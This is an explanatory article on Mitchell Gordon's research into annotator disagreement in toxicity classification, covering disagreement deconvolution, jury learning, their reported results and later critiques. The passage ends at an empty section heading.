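# Mitchell Gordon on annotator disagreement, jury learning and pluralistic alignment

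## Who Mitchell Gordon is and why annotators' disagreement matters

Mitchell L. Gordon is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and are affected by computer systems. Throughout his research, he has studied whose labels a machine learning model should learn when people disagree about the right answer. Online comments are the usual example. Companies pay people to label comments as toxic or harmless, then train software on those labels. These annotators often disagree, but the software has to give one verdict per comment, and the common practice is to use the majority's label. Since 2021 Gordon and his co-authors have argued that this practice hides a choice about whose judgment counts. More recently he has applied the question to the language models behind chatbots, whose users hold different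 values.

Gordon studied computer science at the University of Rochester and then at Stanford, where he earned his doctorate. His dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (Gordon, 2023), brought together "disagreement deconvolution" (2021), a method for adjusting accuracy scores to account for annotators' disagreement, and "jury learning" (2022), a classifier whose builder chooses whose judgments it follows. Michael Bernstein and James Landay supervised the dissertation, which won Stanford's Arthur Samuel Award for the best computer science dissertation.

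Gordon then held a postdoctoral post at the University of Washington. He almost certainly joined MIT in July 2025. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing (2024) announced that start date, and the college's *New Faculty (2025-2026)* includes him in that year's intake. MIT School of Engineering's profile page, *Mitchell Gordon*, gives July 2024 instead, but it also still lists him as working in Washington. He is an assistant professor and, according to MIT EECS's *Mitchell Gordon*, holds a career development chair in communications and technology. His homepage also lists him as a member of technical staff at OpenAI. He was a core contributor to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people on how its models should behave, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that grew out of it in *CoVal*.

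### How labels become a classifier

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have already labeled. To build one for toxic comments, a developer pays several annotators to label each comment in a large set, then combines their answers into a single aggregated label, usually by majority vote, though some teams average the answers or let an expert settle disputes. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the aggregated labels, and the developer then tests the program on comments held back from training. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that Facebook makes the vast majority of its moderation decisions through classifiers, so how developers combine labels affects many people.

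Minority opinions can also be lost during training. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a model will drift towards the largest group's view even if the developer trains on every annotator's separate answer instead of the majority vote. This happens because training lowers the total error, and the largest group supplies the most answers.

Four scores recur in this research. Precision is the share of comments flagged by the classifier that are labelled toxic. Recall is the share of all comments labelled toxic that the classifier flags. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For ratings on a scale, researchers use mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, where lower is better. All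 four scores compare predictions with an accepted answer, which is normally the aggregated label.

Five annotators might rate a comment's toxicity 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", by 3 votes to 2. A classifier that predicts "not toxic" scores 100% on this comment but contradicts two of the five annotators. On a test set made up entirely of 3-to-2 splits, some with a "toxic" majority and some with a "not toxic" one, a classifier that always matched the majority would have perfect precision and recall but agree with only 60% of the individual judgments.

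Averaging has a similar effect. The mean of the five ratings is 1.2, so a model that predicts 1.2 matches the average exactly but misses the five people's own ratings by an average of 1.44 points. The mean is also above the cut-off for "toxic", so the two most common ways of combining these ratings give opposite results.

Annotators often disagree in real datasets. Gordon, Patel and their co-authors trained their jury learning model on 107,620 social media comments with five annotators each. Using the same scale and cut-off, the annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

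Now suppose the comment mocks transgender people, and the two annotators who rated it 3 are transgender. The classifier still scores 100%, because the calculation doesn't record who dissented. But its mistake, if it is one, looks worse, because the two dissenters may know more and would have to live with the comment if it stays up. Gordon and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments than the population at large. Neither consideration proves the dissenters right, and transgender annotators will disagree among themselves too. Still, a developer who knew who the two were might well want to reconsider, but the aggregated label doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

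Majority voting routinely produces this outcome. If five annotators are drawn at random for each comment, a group that makes up a tenth of the pool will hold a majority on fewer than one comment in a hundred. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Few people from these communities work on general crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote will nearly always overrule them.

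### Why annotators disagree

How much this matters depends on why the two annotators dissented. Sometimes an annotator makes a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or skimming a long comment. Collecting more labels fixes this, since mistakes tend to cancel out. Sometimes the instructions are unclear about, for example, whether "toxic" covers swearing between friends, so two careful people may answer different questions. A better definition should help, although Gordon, Zhou and their co-authors cite a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement.

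Other comments are ambiguous. A sarcastic remark shown without its thread can be read two ways, and the same person may choose one reading today and the other next week. Collecting more votes would not settle such a case, but showing annotators more context might.

Some people understand both the task and the comment and still disagree. Davani and colleagues cite work showing that feminist and anti-racist activists label hate speech systematically differently from ordinary crowd workers. Collecting more labels would measure that split more precisely but not remove it. Expertise does not reliably remove disagreement either. In research that the 2021 paper draws on, moderators of one popular Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

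These causes look alike in a single set of labels because they all produce a 3-to-2 vote. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same person to label the same comment twice. Slips and wavering will lead people to contradict themselves, but firm opinions won't. The disagreement deconvolution relies on this difference.

### Signal or noise

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as random error that hides a true label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked that view well before Gordon's first paper on the subject. In 2013 they showed that disagreement reflects ambiguity in the material itself. In 2015 they listed seven "myths" of human annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad.

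Davani and colleagues extended the argument to subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and emotion. They built a model with a shared core for processing text and a separate output for each annotator, so that it predicted each person's answer and took a vote only at the end. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by a pool of 18 annotators, and on six tasks concerning emotions in Reddit posts. On all seven tasks, the model did as well as or better than one trained on majority labels. The spread of its predicted answers also tracked real disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

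That is decent evidence that annotators' differences follow patterns a model can learn, since pure noise would have been unpredictable. But the test still graded the model on how well it matched the majority label, so it can show that keeping annotators separate doesn't reduce accuracy, not that the minority deserves more weight.

This position is now called perspectivism. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish a weak version, in which researchers gather many opinions but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong version, in which they keep every opinion through training and testing. They extend the argument beyond matters of taste, discussing a radiology study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. Basile, Fell and colleagues made the point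 about testing in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), published the same year as the disagreement deconvolution.

Researchers disagree about how to classify Gordon's disagreement deconvolution. Davani and colleagues group it with methods that look for a single "correct" label, whereas Cabitza and colleagues cite it as a way of building disagreement into evaluation. The second reading is better because, although the method filters out slips, it keeps a separate answer for each annotator and compares the classifier with all of them.

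The older view has merit, though, because some labels are simply wrong. *When Annotators Disagree*, a paper on learning from noisy labels, describes a common industry remedy for raters' errors, which is to have each item labelled several times and then take a majority vote or use a similar method. This works for many tasks. If five annotators each have an 80% chance of identifying the animal in a photograph, and they err independently, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. Gordon, Zhou and their co-authors accept this, and consider majority vote sensible for a question like whether an image contains a cat.

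The calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that annotators' errors are independent. With hate speech, there may be no right answer, and Davani and colleagues argue that the errors are not independent either, because an annotator's values shape all of that person's judgments in the same direction. If most annotators share a blind spot, adding more people like them will not correct it.

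Another defence of the single label is that a platform has to either keep a comment or remove it. Users need to know the rules, and two users who post the same thing should be treated the same way. Platforms often ask annotators to apply a written policy, and on this view an annotator who lets a dislike of the policy affect the labels has failed to do the job, even if the objection is sincere. Gordon and colleagues agree that a platform has to make one decision, and they criticise models that only report how opinion divides, because somebody still has to act on the report. But they object to letting the majority of whoever happened to be labelling decide by default.

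Majority vote also does a poor job of making labels consistent. Different annotators usually label different comments, and Davani and colleagues describe how one panel can label a sentence hateful while another labels a similar sentence with the same offensive phrase not hateful, which leaves the training data inconsistent.

In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022), Gordon wrote that "something like 40%" of the labels in a toxic-comment dataset would flip with a different set of randomly chosen annotators. Random selection alone can produce flips on that scale. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, the majority of a random panel of five will call it toxic about 68% of the time, and the majorities of two separate panels will differ about 43% of the time.

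For the rate to reach 40% across a whole dataset, however, most of the comments would have to be about that contested, and the jury learning data do not fit that. If two annotators in that dataset disagree on 35.9% of comments, two panels of five should disagree on fewer, because a majority of five is steadier than one person. Gordon gave no calculation and named no dataset, so his remark may rest on other data or another way of counting, and it is safest to treat it as a rough estimate. Even at half that rate, one label in five would depend on which annotators got the comment, and so would any test score computed from those labels.

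## 2021: correcting accuracy scores for annotators' disagreement

By 2021, classifiers for toxic comments scored as high as .95 ROC AUC in tests, but audits suggested that they performed much worse in use. Gordon and colleagues blamed the tests, which compare each prediction only with the annotators' aggregated label. That year at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, they presented the disagreement deconvolution, which instead estimates how many people would agree with each decision.

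Some annotators' votes are slips, so "The Disagreement Deconvolution" estimates each annotator's primary label instead of counting the raw votes. The primary label is the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times, paying attention and not remembering earlier answers. If someone would call a comment toxic nine times out of ten, their primary label is "toxic" and the tenth answer is a flip. The aim is to remove the flips and keep the disagreements between primary labels.

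### How the correction works

The authors begin with people who labelled the same comment twice. If an annotator flips with probability p each time, the two answers differ only when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore 2p(1 − p), and solving for p gives:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few datasets have enough repeat labels to do this for every person and comment, so the authors pooled comments with similar vote splits, assuming that people change their answers more often on contested ones. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments with four to ten annotators each, and includes 100,696 repeat labels. They sorted the comments into 20 bands by the share of "toxic" votes and calculated p for each band. The average was .122, or about one label in eight.

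They then use p to correct each comment's vote. The observed share of "toxic" votes comes partly from people who hold that view and didn't flip, and partly from people who hold the opposite view and did. With two possible labels, the corrected share is:

(observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

This enlarges the majority unless p is zero, in which case the raw votes stay the same. If the minority's share is smaller than p, the formula gives a negative number, which the authors replace with zero. The comment then counts as unanimous, as it would under majority vote.

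Suppose six annotators call a comment toxic and four don't. In its band, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about .176, and the 6-to-4 split becomes about 65% to 35%. The paper gives .54 and .28 for this comment because it sets aside the other 18% as non-primary labels. Those labels never enter the new test set, and without them the split is again about 65% to 35%.

To build that test set, Gordon and his coauthors draw ten labels per comment at random from the corrected split. They compare the classifier's single prediction with all ten labels, and can then calculate any standard score.

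For datasets without repeated questions, they fall back on singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems that predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar records. A perfect predictor of everyone's primary labels would be wrong exactly as often as people flip, so the predictor's error rate can be used to estimate p. Real predictors also make other mistakes, which inflate the estimate. On the Jigsaw comments, the error rate on held-out labels was .222, far above the .122 from repeated questions. They instead measured the error on the labels the predictor had learned from, which understates its error, and got .163. The two biases partly cancel here, but may not elsewhere. On a set of webpages rated for adult content, the fallback gave .226 and the repeated questions gave .054.

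### What the scores showed

To find out how well any classifier could do, Gordon and his coauthors imagined an oracle classifier that always predicts the majority label. It gets a perfect score on an ordinary test. They then scored it on five datasets against both the raw votes and the corrected ones.

| Task | Score | Raw votes | Corrected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | .697 | .734 |
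| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Precision | .710 | .774 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Recall | .413 | .494 |
| News credibility | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-10h) | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Recall is low because more than half of all "toxic" judgments concern comments that the majority considers harmless, and a classifier that follows the majority perfectly will miss them. Annotators agree far more about which sense of a word a sentence uses, and the majority label works well for that task.

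The credibility result needs the most caution because it comes from 50 articles rated by 26 crowd workers, and the fallback estimate of p, .302, accounts for the whole rise from 49.1% to 62.6%. For toxicity, using the fallback also raises the oracle's ROC AUC on the Jigsaw comments from .734 to .806 and its recall from .494 to .623.

The paper's abstract describes the toxicity result as a correction from .95 to .73 ROC AUC, but these numbers belong to different classifiers. The .95 is the usual score of a trained model, and the .73 is the oracle's corrected score. To compare both scores for a single model, Gordon and his coauthors trained one using a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. After correction, its ROC AUC fell from .973 to .726 and its recall from .827 to .499, while its precision changed little, from .527 to .514. This drop in ROC AUC is about as large as the abstract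 suggests.

They also checked the correction against 577 Jigsaw comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label, which gave them a nearly ideal test set of 2,662 labels. They then took one random answer per person and applied the deconvolution. This closed 27.4% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy on the random answers and its accuracy on the nearly ideal set, and 35.5% of the gap in ROC AUC.

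### Whether the oracle's score is a ceiling

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's corrected scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. This holds for accuracy, because a classifier has to pick one label per comment, and no label can match more people's opinions than the majority's.

The oracle's score is not an upper limit for recall. A classifier that calls every comment toxic has a recall of 1, and the paper's trained model had a higher recall than the oracle, .499 to .494. The oracle's precision is not an upper limit either, since a classifier could score 1 by flagging only one comment that everyone considers toxic.

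ROC AUC depends on how a classifier ranks comments, and the oracle ranks them crudely because it gives only two scores, toxic or not. Most trained models give graded scores. Suppose ten annotators each label three comments. None call the first toxic, four call the second toxic, and all ten call the third toxic. The oracle gives the first two comments the same score, and its ROC AUC against the 30 judgments is .857. A model that scores the comments 0, .4 and 1 gets .946.

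So .734 is not the best possible ROC AUC on the Jigsaw comments. If the authors calculated their trained model's .726 from graded scores, as is usual, that model has more room to improve than the comparison with the oracle suggests. If only a platform's final decision to keep or remove each comment matters, as they could argue, that is a reason to report accuracy, or precision and recall together, rather than ROC AUC. They give no accuracy figure for the Jigsaw comments. Their broader claim, that disagreement limits what a classifier can achieve, is better supported by the accuracy results for the other tasks.

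Small panels also exaggerate agreement. If the population splits evenly over a comment, any five annotators will produce a majority, which will average 69% of the votes. Since Gordon and his coauthors build the oracle from the same votes they test it on, its scores are probably too high. Such estimates can also vary widely with the statistical method. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) used a noise correction credited to Gordon's paper to estimate how much of a classifier's error was unavoidable on a dataset of emotion labels with about three annotators per text. The estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

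### Limits the authors acknowledge

Every annotator has an equal vote, so the easiest way for a model to raise its corrected score is still to agree with the largest group. Gordon and his co-authors call this risk "the tyranny of the majority", and jury learning was Gordon's response the following year. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) proposes a partial remedy for models that predict each annotator's answers separately. It calculates a score for each annotator and then averages those scores, so people who labelled thousands of items count no more than those who labelled a few, but a small group is still outnumbered.

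The annotators may also not resemble the people who will use the system, and no correction to the annotators' votes can add the views of people who never voted.

The method is also limited because it applies one flip probability to everyone in a band. If 20% of annotators firmly hold a minority view and p is .12, the correction reduces their share to about 11%, even if none of them would ever change their answer. The authors concede that the correction may not reduce noise when people differ in how often they flip. They argue that serious errors of this kind are unlikely when many annotators label an item, but only four to ten annotators labeled each Jigsaw comment.

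Finally, the method gives a classifier no credit for an answer that an annotator would have accepted but wouldn't usually choose. For example, a fact-checker who rates the same article differently on two days may find both ratings reasonable.

### Rival ways to score contested labels

Later researchers disagree about whether to remove noise. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results. On subjective questions they treat every label as a valid judgment, so they don't remove any as noise. Their method would give the Jigsaw oracle scores close to those in the raw-vote column above.

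They also prove that majority labels can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of people consider each of six comments harmless, and everyone considers four others toxic. A classifier that calls all ten toxic agrees with 64% of individual judgments, and one that calls all ten harmless agrees with 36%. But the second classifier scores higher against the majority labels, 60% to 40%.

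Treating every label as valid is hard to defend when some annotators are careless. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) still removes noise, but uses information about annotators' backgrounds so that it can discard careless labels and keep systematic disagreement between groups. This handles the firm 20% minority better than a single flip probability does, although the evidence that it recovers the right labels comes from synthetic data.

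Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) address the fact-checker's problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In simulations of choosing a language model to replace human raters, forcing people to pick one answer often did more harm than rater error did. But rater error still distorted estimates of how common toxic content was, so it still matters to anyone who wants an absolute score. They also compared five language models on the comments behind the Jigsaw dataset and found that the usual checks could select a model that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Those comments came with single answers only, so the researchers had to assume how often raters would have accepted a second one.

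Other researchers have models predict the whole split of opinion, such as 65% toxic and 35% not, and score how close the prediction comes. A common measure is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to labels that people chose. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 papers, cites evidence that cross-entropy can penalise errors unfairly and obscure real differences between models. Gordon and his co-authors object that somebody still has to act on the prediction. According to *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), researchers still use accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on subjective tasks.

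A model that scores low against individual annotators may still do as well as a person. In *Underperformance or Pluralism*, Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025) argue that standard scores may underestimate models on subjective tasks, whereas Gordon and his co-authors found the reverse for toxicity. Their measure, F1-kappa, scores each annotator against the others, then scores the model in that annotator's place. On a dataset about moral values, recent language models did as well as the human annotators. The two positions are compatible because a classifier can match a typical person and still make decisions that many people reject.

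Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, draw a much more optimistic conclusion from the same Jigsaw comments. They weight each mistake by how lopsided the vote was, so an error on a 10-to-0 comment counts about seven times as much as one on a 6-to-4 comment, where they consider either label defensible. A simple model with an error rate of 5.3% has a weighted error of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes are on comments where the vote was close.

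On a 6-to-4 comment, the better decision disappoints four people and the worse one disappoints six. Kang and Mussmann count only the additional people disappointed when the classifier makes the worse decision, whereas the deconvolution also counts those whom even the better decision disappoints. Their measure is more useful for deciding which of two classifiers to deploy, and the deconvolution for deciding whether to automate the decision at all. Kang and Mussmann warn that developers could use "low-cost" errors to excuse poor performance on comments that affect marginalised groups. For example, misclassifying a comment that mocks transgender people would count as one of the smallest errors under their measure if annotators split 3 to 2 on it.

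## 2022: choosing whose judgments a classifier follows

The disagreement deconvolution estimated how many people would disagree with a toxicity classifier's decisions, but the classifier still followed the majority. At CHI in 2022, Gordon and six co-authors presented jury learning, which lets the person deploying a classifier (the "practitioner") choose whose judgments it follows. The practitioner fills an imaginary jury with annotators from the training data. The software predicts how each juror would rate a new comment and combines those ratings into the classifier's decision.

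Gordon explained in VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias* that communities have their own norms, so people without children may be the wrong judges of what a parenting forum should allow.

### From twelve seats to a verdict

The jury has twelve seats by default, as in American courts. For each seat, the practitioner can name a particular annotator or describe a kind of person. The description can be as broad as "Black" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman", as long as the dataset records those traits and includes enough people who match. The system then picks matching annotators at random.

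None of these annotators has seen the new comment, so the system has to predict their ratings. When Netflix predicts how much a viewer will like a film, it can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of that film. Nobody has rated the new comment, so Gordon and colleagues joined a language model to a recommender system. The language model, BERTweet, turns the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The recommender, a Deep & Cross Network, combines this list with two others that it learns during training, one for the individual annotator and one for the annotator's groups. Its "cross" layers multiply these numbers together to capture combinations, such as how a certain group reacts to a certain kind of comment, and its "deep" layers pick up less regular patterns. The network then predicts that annotator's rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

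The researchers first adapted BERTweet to toxicity using Jigsaw's comments. They then trained both parts together for two passes through the data. They froze the language model at that point, because such models soon start to memorise their training examples, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

The system fills the twelve seats 100 times, usually with different people, and averages the predicted ratings within each jury. The median of these averages is the verdict, and a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic. Drawing many juries limits the effect of an odd selection or a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most jurors. The system also shows how much the juries agreed, for example that 85% found the comment toxic.

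Gordon and colleagues model individual annotators. Predicting one rating per group would have been simpler, but they avoided it because it commits the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. Modeling individuals also lets their interface show where a juror stands within a group, how that person rated similar comments, and how accurate the system's predictions for that person have been.

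This affects what the practitioner sees more than it affects the verdict. The verdict is the median of 100 random juries' average ratings, which will usually be close to the average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by seats. Two groups with the same mean will therefore have nearly the same effect on the verdict, even if one group's members agree and the other's are sharply divided.

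### Changing the jury

The jury can also change with the topic. In the paper's sample code, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Keywords will miss many relevant comments, and the authors suggest using software that detects topics instead. Someone still has to decide which groups a topic concerns. For example, a comment about transgender athletes might call for more transgender jurors, more women or both.

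The system can also look for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. Suppose three groups have predicted ratings of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8 and hold 8, 2 and 2 seats. The jury's mean is 0.87, so its verdict is that the comment is not toxic. The paper measures the size of a change by squaring the number of seats each group gains or loses and adding the squares.

| Seats | Size of change | Mean rating |
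|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 (original) | 0 | 0.87 |
| 7, 2, 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0.97 |
| 7, 1, 4 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 1.03 |
| 6, 2, 4 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 | 1.07 |

The nearest jury with a mean above 1 is 7, 1 and 4. A jury of 6, 2 and 4 also replaces two jurors, but it is further away because the changes are squared and both seats come from the same group. A jury of 6, 3 and 3 is as near as 7, 1 and 4, with a change of 6, but its mean is exactly 1, so whether it counts as toxic depends on the cut-off. A mean of 1 is harmless under the paper's formula for counterfactual juries but toxic in its experiment with moderators.

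Unless the practitioner runs the calculation on individual annotators, it gives each group a single rating, which hides the within-group disagreement that the rest of the system displays.

### How accurate the predictions were

Gordon and colleagues used the social media comments described earlier, which 17,280 annotators had rated. Each annotator had rated at least 20 comments and answered questions about gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and religion. The researchers tested the system on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that they had kept out of training, and compared it with a BERTweet classifier that gives one answer per comment.

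| Annotators | Standard model (MAE) | Jury learning (MAE) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The results for Black annotators are the best argument for jury learning, because giving them more jury seats would achieve little if the system predicted their ratings badly. The standard model's error was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, and jury learning cut this gap to about 5%.

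When the researchers removed annotators' identities and left only their groups, the error rose to 0.81. Group information therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement over the standard model, and adding identities accounts for the other 0.20.

They also tested whole juries. No comment had twelve annotators, so they used 550 comments with ten and predicted the average of the ten ratings. Jury learning's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. This is a good result, but the test used ten known people, whereas the system normally draws jurors at random from groups. They don't report whether a model with only group information would have predicted those averages just as well.

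### Later tests of predicting individuals

Later researchers have studied which information about annotators improves these predictions. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein found that adding either demographics or survey answers to a comment's text improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding both improved them by 22%.

In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), Fleisig then worked with Jaggi, Murali and colleagues to test three designs on the dataset Gordon's team had used. Collaborative filtering, which learns each annotator's tastes from past ratings, had an error of about 0.80, barely better than the baseline's 0.81. A design that turned a written description of the annotator into an embedding had an error of 0.61, the same as jury learning. The weak result for collaborative filtering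 is probably due more to their version of it than to the technique, since jury learning also borrows from recommender systems and did well on the same data.

Jaggi and colleagues conclude that demographics may add little information beyond survey answers. In three of their four models, adding demographics to the survey answers and past ratings lowered the error by only 0.01. But in their best model it lowered the error from 0.69 to 0.61, so their results leave the question open.

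Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, give stronger evidence against relying on demographics. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on five datasets with 147,297 ratings. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, while giving it each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. Demographics helped mainly with annotators who had a unique combination of traits, because that combination identified them just as an ID would.

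The same thing may have happened in the jury learning test that used only group information. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) count about 2,500 combinations of traits among the 17,172 annotators in that dataset, or roughly seven people per combination. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that Gordon's team never tested IDs without demographics, so it is unclear whether group information improved the full model.

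Orlikowski and colleagues found that neither demographics nor IDs helped for people absent from the training data. Jury learning avoids this problem by drawing its jurors from the training data. But a practitioner who wants jurors from a group missing from the dataset must first recruit some of its members and pay them to label comments.

Xu and colleagues rebuilt jury learning with a newer language model and tested it on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity comments. Annotator overlap between training and testing was only 40% in that dataset, compared with 85% to 92% in the others. This probably explains part of the failure, but not all of it, because the rival models were tested on the same split. Their own model, DEM-MoE, sends each prediction to specialised subnetworks based on the annotator's demographics, and it had the lowest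 error for every demographic group on the toxicity comments.

In a contest that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the winning team showed a language model as many of each annotator's earlier labels as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographics made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model benefited from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. On a set of social media replies that 506 annotators had judged for irony, only the winner did significantly better than a program that always guessed the most common answer.

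The most worrying result for jury learning is that prediction errors were larger for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) report this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, which tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared length of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, that would raise a typical error of 1 point to about 1.2. The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more from the same dissenters may not help.

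Jury learning was not among the 15 algorithms, and its errors were similar across racial groups. But every racial group has its own dissenters, and a group's average error can hide how badly a model predicts their votes. Gordon's team wanted to give dissenters a voice, but this kind of system may get their votes wrong more often than anyone else's.

### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues also wanted to know what juries people would choose. They surveyed 18 content moderators, nearly all of whom worked on Discord, about a hypothetical platform. Each moderator read sample comments and filled twelve jury seats by race, gender and politics. Two misunderstood the "Other" option, which left 16 juries to analyse.

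The annotators behind an average comment in the dataset were 74% White. Compared with this mix, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten had favoured the groups that the sample comments targeted.

These ratios partly reflect the form. About three-quarters of the jurors were non-White (2.9 times 26%). The form listed seven racial categories, and a moderator who spread the seats evenly across them would have chosen a jury that was 86% non-White. The ratio for non-binary jurors is so high mainly because the dataset has so few non-binary annotators.

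When the researchers ran the 16 juries through their system, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Two random annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

The moderators' choice of jury probably accounts for less than the full 13.6%, because the model changed along with the jury. The paper's main text reports no control in which a jury with the dataset's own proportions goes through the same system, and some verdicts would almost certainly have flipped there too. The moderators also did not judge the new verdicts, which the researchers computed after the survey, and their choices had no effect on a real platform.

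### Objections

Jury learning gives much power to whoever picks the jury. A practitioner could leave out an inconvenient group or put racists on the jury, and Gordon and colleagues accept that the resulting classifier would then be racist. They defend the method as a fairer procedure that doesn't guarantee fair results. They want companies to publish their juries and let outsiders try different ones, so that people can object to a selection as lawyers can in an American court. This would improve on majority voting, which hides the choice of whose judgments to follow. But the method doesn't require companies to publish their juries, and users would have to object to the company that picked the jury, while lawyers can object to a judge.

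The seats may also encourage stereotypes, since a practitioner who reserves four of them for women presumably expects women to judge differently. *Jury Learning* responds that its model predicts individuals and its interface displays the disagreement within each group. This answers the charge that the method treats groups as uniform, but a practitioner who exports the classifier and never opens the interface won't see that disagreement. The problem is worse if, as the later findings on demographics suggest, race or gender is a poor guide to how someone will rate a comment. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) suggests an alternative. In it, language models wrote short descriptions of people's values from examples of their ratings, and these descriptions predicted further ratings better than demographics did. A practitioner could use such profiles to seat jurors by their views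 on free speech, for example, instead of using race or gender as a stand-in.

Unlike real jurors, who sometimes change their minds after talking to each other, predicted jurors don't deliberate. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only the ideas of a voting group and of selecting its members. Bernstein, who worked on jury learning, had also studied real online juries with Hu and Whiting. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), their paper on the subject, notes that early remarks can push similar cases towards different verdicts. Leaving out deliberation avoids this problem, but it also means that no juror can point out that a slur is a quotation or explain to another why a phrase is threatening.

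The annotators haven't agreed to serve as jurors. Someone who once rated 20 comments could have their votes predicted on millions more, under rules they have never seen. "Jury Learning" proposes warning future annotators that others may be able to infer their private traits, but it doesn't propose letting them refuse to be jurors or correct the predictions of their votes.

The authors give that warning when discussing privacy, which they call an open problem. A diverse jury may depend on facts such as sexual orientation, which an attacker might be able to link to a person. The authors suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals. The noise tends to harm predictions most for small groups, which are often the ones practitioners want to add. Leaving demographics out of the dataset wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Jaggi and colleagues could predict annotators'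 race and gender from their survey answers much better than chance.

Finally, a platform could blame an unpopular decision on "the jury". Gordon and colleagues warn of this danger and insist that the organisation stays responsible. But they leave open who should control the tool, which comments should go to a jury, and what happens when a human moderator disagrees with the verdict. A platform could use these gaps to avoid blame.

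### Use since 2022

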